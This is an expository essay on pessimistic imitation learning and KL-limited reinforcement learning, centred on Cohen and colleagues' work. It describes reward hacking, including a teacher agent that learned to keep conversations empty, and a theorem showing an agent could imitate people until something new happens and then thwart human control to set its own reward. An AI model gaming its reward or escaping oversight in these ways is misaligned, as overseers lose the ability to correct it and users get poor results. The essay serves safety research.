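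The methods also differ when the demonstrator makes a mistake. Suppose the representative very occasionally sends a client someone else's file. At each step, the imitator is at most twice as likely as she is to do the same, as long as the truth is in its top set. After her first mistake, sending the wrong file is no longer unprecedented, so Cohen and Hutter's agent may start doing it regularly if good rewards follow. Kosoy's agent may too, because it treats anything the adviser might do as safe. The guardrail can still reject the action, provided a theory in its top set counts a leaked file as harm.

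## Can an underestimate restrain an agent trained for reward?

Developers use reinforcement learning to get better results than a system could by copying a person. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to do whatever earns more of it. But the reward usually only roughly matches what the developers want, so the system can learn to earn it in ways they didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a firm rewards its sales agent for cheerful replies from clients, the agent might learn to promise discounts the firm can't honour.

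A common precaution is to limit how far the agent can depart from a base policy, usually a model that predicts what people would do. Cohen and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unreliable if the base policy is a Bayes mixture, even if the people it imitates are entirely trustworthy. They propose using the minimum rule's underestimates as the base policy instead.

### The price of an unlikely action

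The limit can be a cap on the agent's total KL divergence from the base policy, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. If the agent is certain to do something that the base policy does with probability p, that uses ln(1/p) nats. A cap of 10 nats therefore allows behaviour that the base policy shows about once in 22,000 times, and a cap of 20 nats allows behaviour it shows about once in 485 million.

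In the sales example with α = 0.05, an agent that is certain to send one particular answer to the next e-mail pays these prices in nats:

| Answer | Against the Bayes mixture | Against the representative, if hypothesis 1 is true | Against the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| C | 3.22 | infinite | infinite |

The mixture gives C a probability of 4%, so the penalty for sending C is ln 25, or about 3.2 nats. This is well within a limit of 10 nats, so an agent with that limit can send C if it earns a high reward, although the representative would never send it. The minimum gives C a probability of zero, which makes the penalty infinite, so no finite limit would allow the agent to send it.

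A lasting change of behaviour can incur almost as small a penalty as a single action. Suppose one hypothesis, with a weight of 1/1000, predicts that the representative will answer C to every e-mail from now on, and all the others predict that she will never answer C. The mixture then gives an unbroken run of Cs a probability of 1/1000, however long the run is, so the agent can switch to C permanently for a total penalty of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. It incurs all of this on the first e-mail. Bayes' rule then moves all the weight to the hypothesis that predicted C, so the mixture gives each later C a probability of 1 and the agent incurs no further penalty.

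The switch uses so little of the budget because the mixture treats the agent's own actions as evidence about the representative, an error Ortega and colleagues described as self-delusion. Cohen and colleagues define their base policy this way, and language models work similarly, since they predict the next word from all the text so far, including their own. If the agent's actions did not change the mixture's weights, every C would use 6.9 nats, and a budget of 20 nats would allow only two. That would be an improvement, but it would not help if one C is enough to lose the client for good.

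### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that if two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other.

If hypothesis 1 is true, the divergence from the representative to the Bayes mixture is only 0.05 nats, and an agent that behaves exactly like the mixture has zero divergence from it. But the agent's divergence from the representative is infinite, because the agent might send C, which the representative would never send.

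Training can bring the divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator close to zero, and a budget can keep the divergence from the agent to the imitator close to zero. Cohen and colleagues use a single yes-or-no action to prove that the divergence from the agent to the demonstrator can still be arbitrarily large.

### Theorem 1: waiting for something new

The weight of 1/1000 for the hypothesis that predicts C from now on was chosen for convenience. Theorem 1 of the 2024 paper shows that an ideal Bayesian imitator always has such hypotheses. Its hypotheses are all the programs that can predict what comes next, and each extra bit of length halves a program's prior weight. This method is called Solomonoff induction.

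Write K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let U be the measure of success that the agent maximises, E an event that has never happened before, and v any value below the best the agent can expect. When E happens, there is a policy that is worth more than v by the agent's own reckoning, and whose divergence from the mixture over all the steps that U covers is less than

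(c + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(h))) × ln 2

nats. Here ξ(h) is the mixture's probability for the history so far, and c is a constant that covers some fixed pieces of code. The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which makes the limit about twice as large as the proof requires. The proof goes as follows:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy worth more than v. To recognise one, it needs U and the product v × ξ(h).
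2. Take any hypothesis about the demonstrator and make a modified copy. The copy predicts the same as the original until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the demonstrator will follow the policy from step 1.
3. The copy needs only enough extra code to recognise E, run the search and switch over. If this takes Δ bits, the copy has at least 2 to the power −Δ times the original's prior weight.
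4. Until E happens, the original and the copy make the same predictions, so Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their weights.
5. Every hypothesis has such a copy, and the weights of all the originals sum to one. Together the copies therefore hold at least 2 to the power −Δ of the weight, and the agent can adopt the policy they predict for at most Δ × ln 2 nats.

With Δ = 10 bits, the copies have about a thousandth of the weight and the penalty is 6.9 nats, as in the example. Cohen and Hutter used the same method to keep their pessimistic agent from causing unprecedented events. Their copy predicted zero reward after the event, so the agent avoided causing it. Here the copies predict that the demonstrator will suddenly start pursuing reward, which allows the agent to pursue it too.

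The danger depends on which policy earns the most reward. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward to the maximum from then on. If only strategies like this earn close to the maximum reward, and the agent is clever enough to find them, it can imitate people until something new happens and then take control, even if the people it imitated never did anything like this.

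The theorem doesn't show that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is too large. Cohen and colleagues call c small because it covers only a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 100 characters of ordinary program text are 800 bits, or about 555 nats. The theorem matters because its limit doesn't grow with the number of steps. Spread over a million steps, 555 nats is less than a thousandth of a nat per step, which would look like very close imitation.

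More demonstrations hardly help either, because they affect the limit only by using up simple events, so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in someone's second month of life with the simplest in their most recent month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. This is because reaching a particular time step is itself an event, and some enormous numbers, such as 10 to the power 100, have very short descriptions. The agent might have to wait an extremely long time to reach such a time step, so the proof alone isn't alarming. The practical worry is that simple new events also turn up in ordinary life.

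### The same budget against an underestimate

With the minimum rule, the modified copies do no such damage. They are still among the hypotheses, but a hypothesis that gives an action a high probability can't raise the minimum. While the truth is in the top set, the minimum m(a | h) is never above the demonstrator's own probability d(a | h). For an agent with policy π, this means that

ln(π(a | h) / m(a | h)) ≥ ln(π(a | h) / d(a | h))

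Averaging over the agent's actions gives Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 4: if a policy's KL divergence from the underestimate is within a given limit, so is its KL divergence from the demonstrator. In the table, the penalty in the last column is never lower than the one in the column before it, whereas the mixture's penalty is too low for both B and C. Cohen and colleagues describe the change from the mixture to the underestimate as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

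The proof that the truth rarely leaves the top set holds when only the demonstrator's actions change the weights, as in the 2022 rule of Cohen and colleagues. The 2024 paper defines the weights using the whole history, including the agent's actions, so the guarantee can fail. If hypothesis 3 is true and α = 0.05, an agent could remove it from the top set by sending two As in a row. The minima for A and B would then be higher than the representative's own probabilities. The designer therefore has to exclude the agent's actions from the evidence.

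An agent under this limit must also be able to decline to act. In the sales example, the minima sum to 0.6, so an agent that never asks for help uses at least ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, per e-mail, and a limit of 20 nats allows at most 39 e-mails. In the example with a lasting switch to C, an α of 0.0001 would put the odd hypothesis in the top set. That hypothesis assigns zero probability to A and B, and the others assign zero to C, so any action would use infinitely many nats and the agent has to ask for help. If the representative answers A or B, that rules out the odd hypothesis.

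Cohen and colleagues find it encouraging that the cubes of the imitator's query probabilities have a finite sum. But this result doesn't automatically apply to an agent trained for reward, because the imitator always assigns all the leftover probability to asking, while the agent can use its budget to avoid asking.

Even with a perfect model of the demonstrator, a KL limit protects only weakly against things she would do very rarely. With a limit of 10 nats, an agent could raise the probability of an event from one in a billion to about one half. The imitator is much more tightly constrained, because it at most doubles the demonstrator's probability of an action at each step.

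Other measures of distance can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. If hypothesis 1 is true and C earns the most reward, an agent with a total variation limit of 0.1 can send C 10% of the time, even if the base policy is the representative herself. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximise expected reward become more likely, which is the wrong result if the reward is faulty.

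### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether a real agent would exploit its base policy in this way, Cohen and colleagues trained one to play a teacher talking with a student. Mixtral, a language model then close to the state of the art, wrote the student's lines and served as the teacher's base policy. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, based on a second program's rating of how positive the reply was. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

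They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for each nat of divergence. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent never learned anything. They then built the agent so that its total divergence over a conversation couldn't exceed a set budget, and trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

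The agents with 20 nats learned to keep the conversation empty. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and many more replies fit into a conversation when both sides stay silent. These agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Ten nats were too few for the agents to change the spacing or ensure that every reply was empty, but they used almost all of them to make empty replies more likely. As in the proof of Theorem 1, the agents used most of the nats at the beginning, because once the transcript contained a few empty lines, Mixtral itself assigned a higher probability to further empty lines.

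GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, compared transcripts in pairs. It judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It preferred the 10-nat agent's teacher to the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. GPT-3.5-turbo was a fairly weak model even in 2024, but recognizing that a teacher who ignores an unhappy student is doing badly doesn't require a strong one.

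Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the same total budget halved the average divergence per token. But agents with a 10-nat budget gave empty replies about as often as before, and agents with a 20-nat budget gave them more often. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent still behaves like its base model.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the agents were further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Ten nats corresponds to behaviour that appears in about one in 22,000 conversations, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who stays silent while a student confides in her. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. The experiment also leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is a simple strategy for reasons unrelated to its high reward. Most importantly, it tested only the faulty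 base policy and not the proposed replacement, because they had no practical way to compute the minimum rule for a language model.

A reader on the forum LessWrong, discussing the paper by Cohen and colleagues, compared the silent teacher to adversarial images, which are pictures altered slightly so that a program misclassifies them. The reader wondered whether it would help to check an agent's behaviour at several scales, since a summary such as "the teacher never speaks" looks odd even if each empty line looks normal. The reader also noted that a limit relative to the true demonstrator would do this automatically.

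### KL limits since 2024

When Cohen and colleagues published the paper at a conference in July 2025, its abstract still described all leading language models as KL-regularised, which was too strong a claim by then. This matters because a better base policy can't make a system safer if its developers have stopped using one. The training method in *DAPO* (2025) leaves out the KL term for models that learn to reason at length, because these models have to move far from their starting point anyway. It rewards correct final answers, which are harder to fake than a good impression. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of such projects, lists several others that omit the term, and two that keep it and also report large improvements. In another project, Skywork-OR1, the KL term pulled the model back towards its starting point and progress stalled.

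Where the reward is easier to exploit, KL penalties have a mixed record. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models using rewards from a smaller judge model, then graded the results with a stronger one. They left out the KL penalty by default because they hadn't found that it improved performance. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a method that steers training towards regions where the reward is more accurate did better than a KL penalty. But in *SpatialThinker* (2025), a small KL penalty gave the best overall results on questions about spatial relations, and removing it noticeably reduced performance. None of these results shows whether the base model's uncertainty caused the KL penalty's shortcomings, as the 2024 theory would predict.

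Some of the problems don't come from imitation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that holding an agent close to a poor base policy keeps its performance poor, while a looser limit lets it exploit errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Raising the chance of an outcome from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds only about 0.013 nats to the KL divergence. If the reward overrates that outcome by enough, the agent's average reward rises sharply while its real performance stays the same. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors, so this is a warning about future rewards. The minimum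 rule wouldn't prevent this failure, because it can happen even when the base policy is the demonstrator herself.

Chi-squared divergence penalises unlikely behaviour much more steeply than KL divergence does. If the weight of a strange hypothesis halves, the KL penalty for following it rises by only 0.69 nats, while the chi-squared penalty roughly doubles. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports that chi-squared limits tended to do as well as KL limits or better in five environments where unrestricted training led to reward hacking. In *SpatialThinker*, though, a chi-squared penalty did worse than a KL penalty, and on several tasks worse than no penalty. Like a KL limit, a chi-squared limit still allows any behaviour that has nonzero probability under the base policy if the limit is loose enough.

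### Has anyone built one?

No published system seems to use the pessimistic imitator as a base policy. Cohen and colleagues thought an ensemble of models might be a step towards one, but were reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. Language models also give almost every word some probability, so the minimum probability across an ensemble is rarely zero. A budget of 20 nats rules out a course of behaviour only if its combined minimum probability is below about two in a billion.

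The most similar programs produce an output only where several models agree. Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on image generation with two ordinary sources and a third that hid a credit card number in its pictures. Their program used the average of the two lowest probabilities, which is slightly less strict than the minimum. Over 30 prompts it never returned a picture with a hidden number, while choosing a source at random would return one a third of the time. With one attempt per prompt it returned nothing 37% of the time, and with four attempts it always returned a picture. The test was easy because the bad source gave its own pictures a probability of one and all others zero. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long answers.

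*Defense via Consensus* (2026) applies a minimum to language models one token at a time to stop a model that learns from other models' outputs from picking up their hidden traits. In tests on two models, the plain minimum abstained far more often than a looser rule that uses the median of a base model's probability and those of two reference models. One of the models got stuck in the middle of an animal's name or just after it, because the two reference models had no next token in common. The paper doesn't test Theorem 4, because its method filters training material and doesn't limit an agent that pursues reward.

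Other researchers have made the reward pessimistic instead of the base policy. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained an agent on such a reward. The agent did better without a KL limit than with one, even though it moved far from its base model. With the ordinary reward, removing the limit led to reward hacking. *Safety cases for Pessimism*, an undated proposal, would train an "adversary" to find a model of the world that fits the data almost as well as the best one but gives the agent as little reward as possible. The agent would then learn inside that model. This would avoid listing and weighing every hypothesis, but the proposal includes no experiment, and it would work only if training can find the pessimistic models that matter.

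## What is lost when the learner is too cautious?

Caution has drawbacks even when every guarantee holds. The demonstrator spends time answering questions, and other people may have to wait while she does. The learner repeats the demonstrator's mistakes, and it may never discover a better action because nobody has tried it. Raising α means the learner asks fewer questions, but it doesn't stop it from repeating her mistakes or help it discover untried actions.

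### One hypothesis that disagrees

Suppose one hypothesis has a weight of 0.99 and gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1. A second hypothesis has the remaining weight of 0.01 and gives B a probability of 1. If α is 0.01 or less, both are in the top set. The lowest probability in the set is 0 for A and 0.1 for B, so the imitator sends B 10% of the time and asks the other 90%. It never sends A on its own, even though it estimates that the representative chooses A 89% of the time.

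While this lasts, clients get B too often. If the first hypothesis is true, the representative alone would send B to 10% of them. The imitator sends B to 10% by itself, and the representative sends it to another 9% when the imitator asks her. Caution about A has nearly doubled the frequency of B, which costs the firm money if B is a refund.

But the imitator needs only 1.1 questions on average to resolve the doubt, because each question has a 90% chance of producing an A, which refutes the dissenting hypothesis.

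Milder disagreement can take far more answers to resolve. If the dissenting hypothesis gave A and B probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the imitator would ask only 10% of the time. But each A would cut that hypothesis's odds by only a ninth, and each B would double them. With α at one in a million, removing the hypothesis takes about 250 answers, spread over roughly 2,500 e-mails. Those answers only establish whether she sends A 80% or 90% of the time, which may hardly matter.

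A designer could avoid those questions by having the imitator rescale its minima whenever θ is 0.1 or less. As long as the truth is in the top set, each action's probability would be at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the demonstrator's, compared with 1.1 times with asking. Actions the demonstrator never takes would still have zero probability. But the imitator would never resolve the disagreement, so the small excess would persist and could multiply over a long series of actions.

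### While the demonstrator answers

In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues list as a limitation that the learner has to ask instead of acting. How serious this is depends on what happens before the answer arrives. A client can wait an hour for a restaurant recommendation, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 90 metres in the three seconds a passenger might need to look up and answer.

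One hypothesis in the car's top set might rule out braking because the road may be icy, while another rules out swerving because there may be a car in the next lane. Both actions then have a minimum probability of zero, so the car asks. While it waits, it carries straight on, which may be the one action every hypothesis rules out. Chow's rule for rejecting doubtful cases would include the harm from waiting in the penalty for asking. The minimum rule leaves it out, because θ depends only on how far the hypotheses disagree.

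Sometimes the learner can ask before the answer is urgent. Cohen and colleagues describe work by Brown and colleagues in which the imitator can ask at any time how the demonstrator would act in any of a finite number of situations. It asks mainly about the situations where it thinks most is at stake. These imitators needed few answers and kept their losses small. But someone has to be able to describe the situations in advance, and the minimum rule is most useful in situations that nobody foresaw.

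### A faithful copy of her faults

The imitator learns what the representative does, not how clients respond. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true, so she sends A to 70% of clients and B to 30%. Suppose also that 60% of clients renew their contracts after an A but only 40% after a B. She then keeps 54% of clients, whereas sending A to everyone would keep 60%. However much experience it has, a perfect imitator of her will get 600 fewer renewals per 10,000 e-mails than it would by always sending A.

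An agent trained for reward could notice the difference, but a limit that keeps its behavior close to hers also restricts harmless improvements. With a KL budget of 20 nats for the 10,000 e-mails, the agent's best strategy is to spread the budget evenly, which raises A's share from 70% to just under 73% and gains about 57 of the 600 renewals. Cohen and colleagues accept this kind of loss and say their method offers a way to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not to the best performance possible.

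Copying can also fail when the demonstrator has no faults but knows something the learner doesn't. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick fruit by copying people. People can feel whether a fruit is ripe, but the robot can only look. When the robot is unsure, it should turn the fruit around and inspect the other side, but nobody demonstrates this because people don't need to.

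In the worked example, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 points and the other hides a tiger that carries a 100-point penalty. Listening first has a one-point penalty and, in the simplest version, always reveals where the tiger is. The expert already knows, so she opens the right door without listening, choosing each door in about half of her demonstrations. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a learner that reproduces those proportions loses 45 points on average, whereas a learner that listens first gains 9.

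The minimum rule makes this worse. After enough demonstrations, all the leading hypotheses predict that the expert opens each door half the time, so the imitator opens one at random without asking. Because the expert never listens, the imitator doesn't either, even though listening is the only safe way to find out where the tiger is. The guarantee for whole histories doesn't apply here because the setting isn't fair. A door always has gold behind it when the expert chooses it, but only half the time when the imitator does.

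Vuorio and colleagues use the demonstrations to infer what the expert is trying to achieve. They add a prior belief about how bad it is to do things she never did, and then compute the policy with the best average result. In their experiments, the learner explored when it lacked the expert's knowledge and otherwise behaved as she did. But the designer has to specify how bad exploring is, and the minimum rule appeals mainly to people who can't estimate that.

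### Caution that confirms itself

A cautious learner may also have no demonstrator to copy. Suppose it has 100 rounds, and in each round it can choose a known action or an untried one. The known action gives a reward of 0.6. The untried action's reward is either always 0.9 or always 0.4, with equal probability.

A learner that judges each action by its worst case compares the known action's 0.6 with the other action's 0.4, so it always takes the known action and earns 60. A learner that tries the other action once and then keeps whichever is better earns 90 if the other action is better and 0.4 + 99 × 0.6 = 59.8 if it is worse, for an average of 74.9. The cautious learner therefore earns 14.9 less on average in order to avoid a possible loss of 0.2.

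The overly cautious learner also never finds out that it was wrong, because taking the known action provides no evidence about the untried one. It would make the same choice after a million rounds.

The answer changes if the bad case is irreversible. If the untried action might yield nothing and leave the learner with nothing from then on, trying it earns either 90 or zero. That averages 45, which is less than the cautious learner's 60.

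The chance that the untried action is the better one must exceed these levels before trying it pays on average:

| Rounds left | Bad case pays 0.4 and the learner can go back | Bad case pays nothing for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 67% |

A long future is a strong reason to experiment if the learner can go back after a bad round, because it can use what it learned in every later round. If the action can't be undone, a longer future doesn't help, since it raises the possible loss as much as the possible gain. Many people would want more than a 67% chance of success before taking an irreversible action, because deciding by the average means accepting a one-in-three chance of permanent ruin whenever the possible gain is large enough.

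Cohen and Hutter gave their pessimistic agent a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. If the mentor occasionally takes an action the agent hasn't tried, the agent sees what happens and can revise its worst-case estimate. If the mentor never takes that action, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either, and any improvement it would bring goes undiscovered.

Gaskett found in 2003 that planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good, according to a survey that Cohen and Hutter cite. He proposed a milder version in which the agent assumes that at each future step it will take the worst action instead of the best, with a probability the designer can adjust. Agents with the most cautious guardrails also earned little reward in the slot-machine test by Bengio and colleagues.

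### Acting on the best case

Under the opposite rule, optimism under uncertainty, the learner chooses the plan with the highest best case. An optimist values the untried action at 0.9, tries it, and goes back to the known action if it gets only 0.4. Sunehag and Hutter (2015) developed such agents in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*. Cohen and Hutter based their pessimistic agent on them, replacing the maximum over models with a minimum.

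An optimistic learner tends to correct its own mistakes, because acting on a model that is too optimistic produces evidence against that model. A pessimistic learner avoids the actions that could show its most pessimistic model to be wrong.

Sunehag and Hutter compare an option that returns between 0.7 and 0.8 with one that returns between 0.2 and 0.85. If every value in each range is equally likely, the averages are 0.75 and 0.525, but an optimist takes the riskier option because 0.85 is more than 0.8. If the choice is made only once, the optimist can expect a lower return. If the learner will face the same choice many times and each option's return is fixed, trying the risky option once loses an average of 0.225 and gains an average of about 0.008 in each later round, because the learner stays with it only if it turns out better. Trying it is worthwhile on average if about thirty or more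 rounds remain.

A Bayesian who could plan her whole future would make this calculation and wouldn't need optimism. Sunehag and Hutter argue that real agents can't plan that far ahead. If an agent discounts each further step by a factor of 0.99999, about 100,000 future steps matter to it, and simulating them all before every decision is infeasible. An agent that maximises its average reward over a much shorter period may never experiment and may therefore keep a poor policy indefinitely. Sunehag and Hutter therefore loosen the usual axioms of rational choice, much as Gilboa and Schmeidler did, but in a way that permits optimism.

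*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) summarises an earlier result as showing that maximising expected utility can be strictly worse than optimism. This is true of guarantees that hold whichever environment is real, but it doesn't mean that an optimist does better on average by the Bayesian's own beliefs. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves such a guarantee: optimistic agents eventually act optimally if the true environment belongs to a known finite or compact class. In the deterministic case, it also limits the number of steps on which they do noticeably worse than they could.

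But Sunehag and Hutter point out that, by this standard, an agent that destroys itself makes no further errors. When the untried action may give no reward forever, the optimist still takes it and averages a reward of 45 instead of 60. Cohen and Hutter report a proof that, in general environments, an agent guaranteed to eventually act optimally cannot behave safely.

Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining caution with optimism. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under some hypothesis, then chooses optimistically among the rest. In the 100-round example, this agent would get 74.9 by trying the untried action when the bad case is 0.4, and 60 by avoiding it when the bad case is permanent ruin.

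The pessimistic step fails when the agent can't tell which of two actions leads to permanent bliss and which to permanent misery, because it rules out both. With a rich collection of hypotheses, it would rule out almost everything unless it had a cut-off such as α.

### Learning from recordings alone

In offline reinforcement learning, a learner must pick a policy using only records of which actions people took and what reward followed. It can't ask questions or try actions itself. This approach suits fields such as medicine, where experimenting on patients to improve a policy may not be an option.

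The obvious approach is to choose the action with the highest average reward in the recordings. This goes wrong when an action appears only a few times, because a little luck can make it look excellent. A pessimistic learner instead ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true average probably exceeds. For rewards between 0 and 1, a standard bound is

average − √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

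where n is the number of times the action appears and δ is the accepted chance that the true average is below the bound. A smaller δ makes the learner more pessimistic. Suppose a firm has 1,000 records of its usual offer and a much smaller number of a new contract:

| Action | Records | Average reward | Bound, δ = 0.05 | Bound, δ = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual offer | 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
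| New contract | 4 | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0 |
| New contract | 20 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| New contract | 100 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

With four records of the contract, both learners stay with the usual offer. With 20, the learner with δ = 0.05 switches and the more cautious one doesn't. With 100, both switch. This kind of pessimism fades as evidence accumulates, but an action that nobody ever records keeps the lowest possible value.

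The benefit of pessimism is that the recordings don't have to cover every action well. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) measures coverage by a number C*. In the simplest case, with one repeated decision, C* is one divided by the share of records that show the best action. The pessimistic learner's expected loss is then on the order of √(C*/N), where N is the number of records. If one record in a hundred shows the best action and there are 10,000 records, that is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bad actions can be rare in the records without increasing this loss, because the learner avoids actions it knows little about.

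Rashidinejad and colleagues also show that pessimism is sometimes worse than copying. If the people in the recordings chose the best action 80% of the time, the learner can pick the most common action. With 100 records, the chance that this fails is at most about two in ten billion, while the bound on the pessimistic learner's loss is still about 0.11. But copying works only if the best action is in the majority, and the learner may not know whether it is. Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that for a single repeated decision, the pessimistic method can't achieve the best possible rate for every kind of recording unless the designer knows which kind it is.

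The result is more favourable when the learner has to act in several different situations. If each decision is separate, the pessimistic method achieves the best possible rate across the whole range of recordings, from expert ones to those that cover everything. Its loss falls in proportion to 1/N when the recordings are close to expert and 1/√N otherwise. A similar result has been proved for decisions that affect later situations, except in a middle range, where it is only conjectured.

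Besides these theorems, Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a pattern in earlier experiments. Methods that keep the learner's policy close to the recorded one tended to do better when the recordings came from near-experts, while methods that build a pessimistic model of the world tended to do better when the recorded actions were random. This makes sense because staying close to the recorded behaviour helps only if that behaviour was good.

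A Bayesian can leave out the penalty and rely on her prior to reduce estimates inflated by luck. Suppose her prior counts as ten imaginary records with an average of 0.5. After four real records of the new contract, she estimates its value at 0.61, slightly above 0.60 for the usual offer, and switches. If the imaginary average is 0.4, her estimate is 0.54 and she keeps the usual offer. She avoids a blanket preference for familiar actions, but with so few records her decision depends on how well she chose the prior.

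### Can precaution forbid everything?

In law and public policy, the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause serious harm until somebody shows that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that this can forbid every option, including inaction. A regulator that approves a new medicine may expose patients to unknown side effects, and one that delays it may let other patients die of the disease it treats, so the principle forbids both.

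The minimum rule can end up in the same position if the minimum is zero for every action. The imitator avoids this because it can ask for help, and the rule never checks whether asking could cause harm. Similarly, Cohen and Hutter's agent never checks the worst case of deferring to its mentor.

This exemption is reasonable for an imitator, which aims to behave as the demonstrator would, because the demonstrator's own choice automatically meets that standard. But she then has to make the decision that the rule left unresolved. She would also be unable to decide if she followed the strong precautionary principle, so she has to weigh one risk against another. The learner therefore avoids Sunstein's objection, without refuting it, by leaving the weighing to a safe adviser, but a government regulator may have nobody else to ask.

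Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches an agent and intervenes may not recognise that a series of actions leads to disaster, even if the series is so complicated that she would never follow it herself. It is therefore safer for the learner to ask her what she would do than to ask her to approve what it wants to do.

### What a question is worth

Suppose the learner in the 100-round example can ask someone who knows whether the untried action is good. It then earns 90 or 60, which is 75 on average. If a bad action gives a reward of 0.4 and the learner can go back, trying the action earns 74.9 on average, so the answer is worth only 0.1. If a bad action causes permanent ruin, the learner can average at most 60 without asking, so the answer is worth 15, or 150 times as much.

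She also has to be reliable. If she is right with probability r, a learner that follows her advice in the irreversible case earns 30 + 45r on average. That is 70.5 when r is 90% and 60 when r is two-thirds, which is the same as staying with the known action. When r is below two-thirds, following her advice earns less than the known action.

Delay also reduces the value of advice. If the learner earns nothing while it waits, a perfect answer is worth waiting up to 20 rounds for in the irreversible case, but not even one round when the learner can go back. Slow advice is much less of a problem if the learner can keep taking the known action in the meantime, because it then never does worse by waiting than by staying with that action permanently. The car in the emergency has no safe action to take while it waits, so its designer needs to provide one before it sets out, for instance by making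 it drive slowly enough to stop.
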